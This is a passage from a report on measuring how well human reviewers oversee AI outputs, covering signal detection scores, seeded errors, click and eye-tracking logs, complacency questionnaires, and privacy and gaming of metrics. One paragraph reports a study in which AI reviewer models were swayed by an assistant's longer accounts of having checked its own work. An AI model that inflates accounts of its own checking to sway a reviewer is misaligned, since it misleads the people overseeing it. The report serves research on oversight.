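| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
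| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Readier to accept | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Discriminates less well | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Approves a quarter of outputs unread | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

The last three reviewers have the same catch rate but need different help. The one who accepts more readily can still tell right from wrong as well as before and may need a clearer idea of the stakes. The one who is worse at telling them apart needs training or better information.

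Accepting outputs more readily is sometimes better. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a missed error takes 300 minutes to fix and a mistaken rejection wastes 12 minutes. Mistakes then waste an average of 2.4 minutes per output for the first reviewer, 2.8 for the one who accepts more readily and 5.2 for the one who is worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If the system improves until only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer who accepts more readily wastes less time than the first (1.0 minute per output against 1.5).

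The reviewer who leaves a quarter of the outputs unread judges the rest as well and as strictly as the first reviewer, yet has a lower d′ and a higher c because of the skipped checks. Someone looking only at these figures would wrongly conclude that the reviewer discriminates poorly and accepts outputs too readily when reading them.

In an experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a change in c that accuracy scores did not reveal. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to decide that the theme was there, but their accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly from those of participants without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not affect c. All participants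 did the task themselves rather than reviewing finished work, so the result may not fully apply to reviewers.

False alarms also matter when AI models do the reviewing, because a high catch rate alone can make a poor reviewer look excellent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught more than 99% of the errors. But when a recommendation came with a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it, the model most prone to rejecting recommendations went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to rejecting 96%.

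### Clicks and eye movements

Because seeded errors are scarce, organisations may want to monitor reviewers' daily checking. The most direct measure is the one the Berlin group used, the share of the necessary information that a reviewer opens, since a reviewer who hasn't opened the relevant reading can hardly verify it. But a complete check is little reassurance, because some of the Berlin students opened everything they needed and still failed to take in what it showed.

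There is some evidence that where people look predicts what they miss. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites eye-tracking research in which people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Zhang and colleagues found that the total time drivers in a self-driving simulator spent looking at the road ahead predicted how well they detected pedestrians. However, two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen failed, so putting the information in front of people isn't enough to prevent it.

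Total looking time leaves out the order in which people look at things. Gaze entropy measures how spread out or unpredictable their eye movements are. If pᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a look at area i leads next to area j, then

stationary entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

transition entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Someone who looks equally often at three displays has a stationary entropy of 1.58 bits, while someone who directs 90% of their looks at one display and 5% at each of the others has 0.57 bits. If the first person always looks at the displays in the same order, their transition entropy is zero, because the current display always predicts the next one.

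Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, applied these formulas to the experiment in which Sato's group varied tracking difficulty and message frequency. Harder tracking lowered transition entropy from 0.23 to 0.19, as participants concentrated on the target. More frequent messages raised it from 0.19 to 0.22. Because these effects go in opposite directions, an operator with a harder task and more interruptions might have an ordinary score.

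*Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), another reanalysis, found that people with less predictable eye movements (higher entropy) had a higher opinion of the automation's performance. High entropy could therefore accompany an easy task, frequent interruptions or trust in the system. Neither reanalysis tested whether entropy predicted missed errors, so a manager would have no basis for deciding what score should cause concern.

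Eye movements may better distinguish disengagement from declining vigilance. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the researchers assumed that longer waits would make people disengage.

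After longer waits, participants moved their eyes less often and held each gaze for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and held each gaze more briefly. A computer model used such eye data to predict whether a participant would respond quickly or slowly. It was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Longer waits made participants slower but had no clear effect on their accuracy. However, Ficarella and colleagues excluded the trials in which participants gave no answer, about 10% of them. In some of these trials, participants may have failed to notice a change, which is the kind of omission a supervisor's employer would most want to predict. The eye movements are also not a test for complacency, since people can disengage during a long wait even if they distrust the autopilot.

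Resumption lag is easy to record but can mislead. People can resume promptly but at the wrong step, as students did after very short interruptions in a study by Altmann and colleagues. A long lag might mean that a reviewer is struggling to find their place or carefully rereading the previous page.

### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire on how prone people are to complacency dates from the early 1990s. Its questions are largely about attitudes to technology, such as whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* tested 12 of its 16 items on 475 people online. The answers did not fit the four categories the questionnaire was supposed to measure, and total scores had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how often people said they would monitor automation.

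The researchers wrote new survey items about monitoring itself, such as whether constantly monitoring an automated system is "a waste of time". People who agreed with these items said they would monitor less (−0.38). But both answers came from the same survey, and people were imagining what they would do on a busy day. The study did not observe anyone monitoring a system or missing an error.

Other questionnaires have sometimes predicted behaviour. In the study Gawron described, people who scored high on reliance were worse monitors. Trust ratings are less consistent. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers often use unvalidated questionnaires, and that a single trust score can mix different attitudes.

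In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) used data from ten people to train a model to recognise excessive or insufficient trust from eye movements. The model learned partly from trust questionnaires that participants filled in after every six tasks, and partly from a mathematical model's estimates of trust for the tasks in between. The eye-movement model may be a convenient substitute for the questionnaire, but it can't show who misses errors if the questionnaire doesn't.

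### Telling the failures apart in a log

Combining seeded errors with activity logs could show why a reviewer missed an error. The log would need to record when the reviewer opened each necessary piece of information, when they left the task and what interrupted them. The experiments in earlier sections suggest the following patterns, which researchers would still have to test.

| What the log shows about missed seeds | Likely cause |
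|---|---|
| The reviewer never started the check, and starts fewer checks the longer the system goes without a known error | Complacency |
| The reviewer started the check but abandoned it, or skipped part of it, around the time of an interruption | Attention fragmentation |
| The reviewer misses more late in a session and recovers after a break | Vigilance decrement |
| The reviewer completes the check but misses the same kind of error at any time of day | Lack of skill, or not knowing what to look for |

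Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example never started checking nine of the 15 seeds they missed, abandoned checks on four after interruptions, and fully checked the other two without seeing the error. They would have started checks on 41 of the 50 seeded outputs (82%), completed 37 of those (90%) and seen the error in 35 of those (95%). Getting reviewers to start more checks looks like the most promising remedy. But with only 15 misses, the true share due to unstarted checks could be from about 36% to 80%.

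Complacency and falling vigilance are easy to confuse because both can develop during a long run of correct outputs. A break helps to tell them apart because it rests the reviewer without changing the system's record. Falling vigilance is the more likely explanation if the reviewer starts checking properly again after a break, whereas complacency is more likely if they do so only after discovering an error. The organisation would also have to rule out a longer queue of work, which can reduce checking at any point, and confirm that the skipped checks were worth making.

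To measure the effect of interruptions, analysts should compare interrupted checks with uninterrupted checks of similar outputs that had reached the same point in the check. Otherwise the comparison is skewed, because longer checks are more likely to be interrupted and also give the reviewer more opportunities to give up. Analysts should also separate outside interruptions, such as phone calls, from diversions the reviewer chose. Someone who leaves a check to watch a video may do so because they trust the system, in which case complacency caused the fragmentation.

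Some checks do not appear in a log, as in Han and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. An employer who assumed that every missing click meant a skipped check would wrongly accuse some of its best reviewers.

### Privacy and gaming

Detailed monitoring is intrusive. A log of every click and pause also records toilet breaks and private messages, and an eye tracker that counts blinks can show that someone slept badly. Gaze data adds little to what seeded errors and click logs show about what supervisors miss, so it is hard to justify outside research or jobs where a lapse could kill someone.

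People also change their behaviour to suit the measure. If managers reward reviewers for opening every panel, reviewers can click through them without reading, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. If managers count only the seeds caught, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected threats, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

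An organisation can reduce these problems by telling reviewers that it uses seeds, reporting results by team and deleting the detailed logs once it has analysed them. It can then use the results to compare procedures, such as two ways of presenting an agent's requests. This comparison requires fewer seeds per person than ranking individuals does. To discipline or retrain someone based on a score, the organisation needs far more than 50 seeds.
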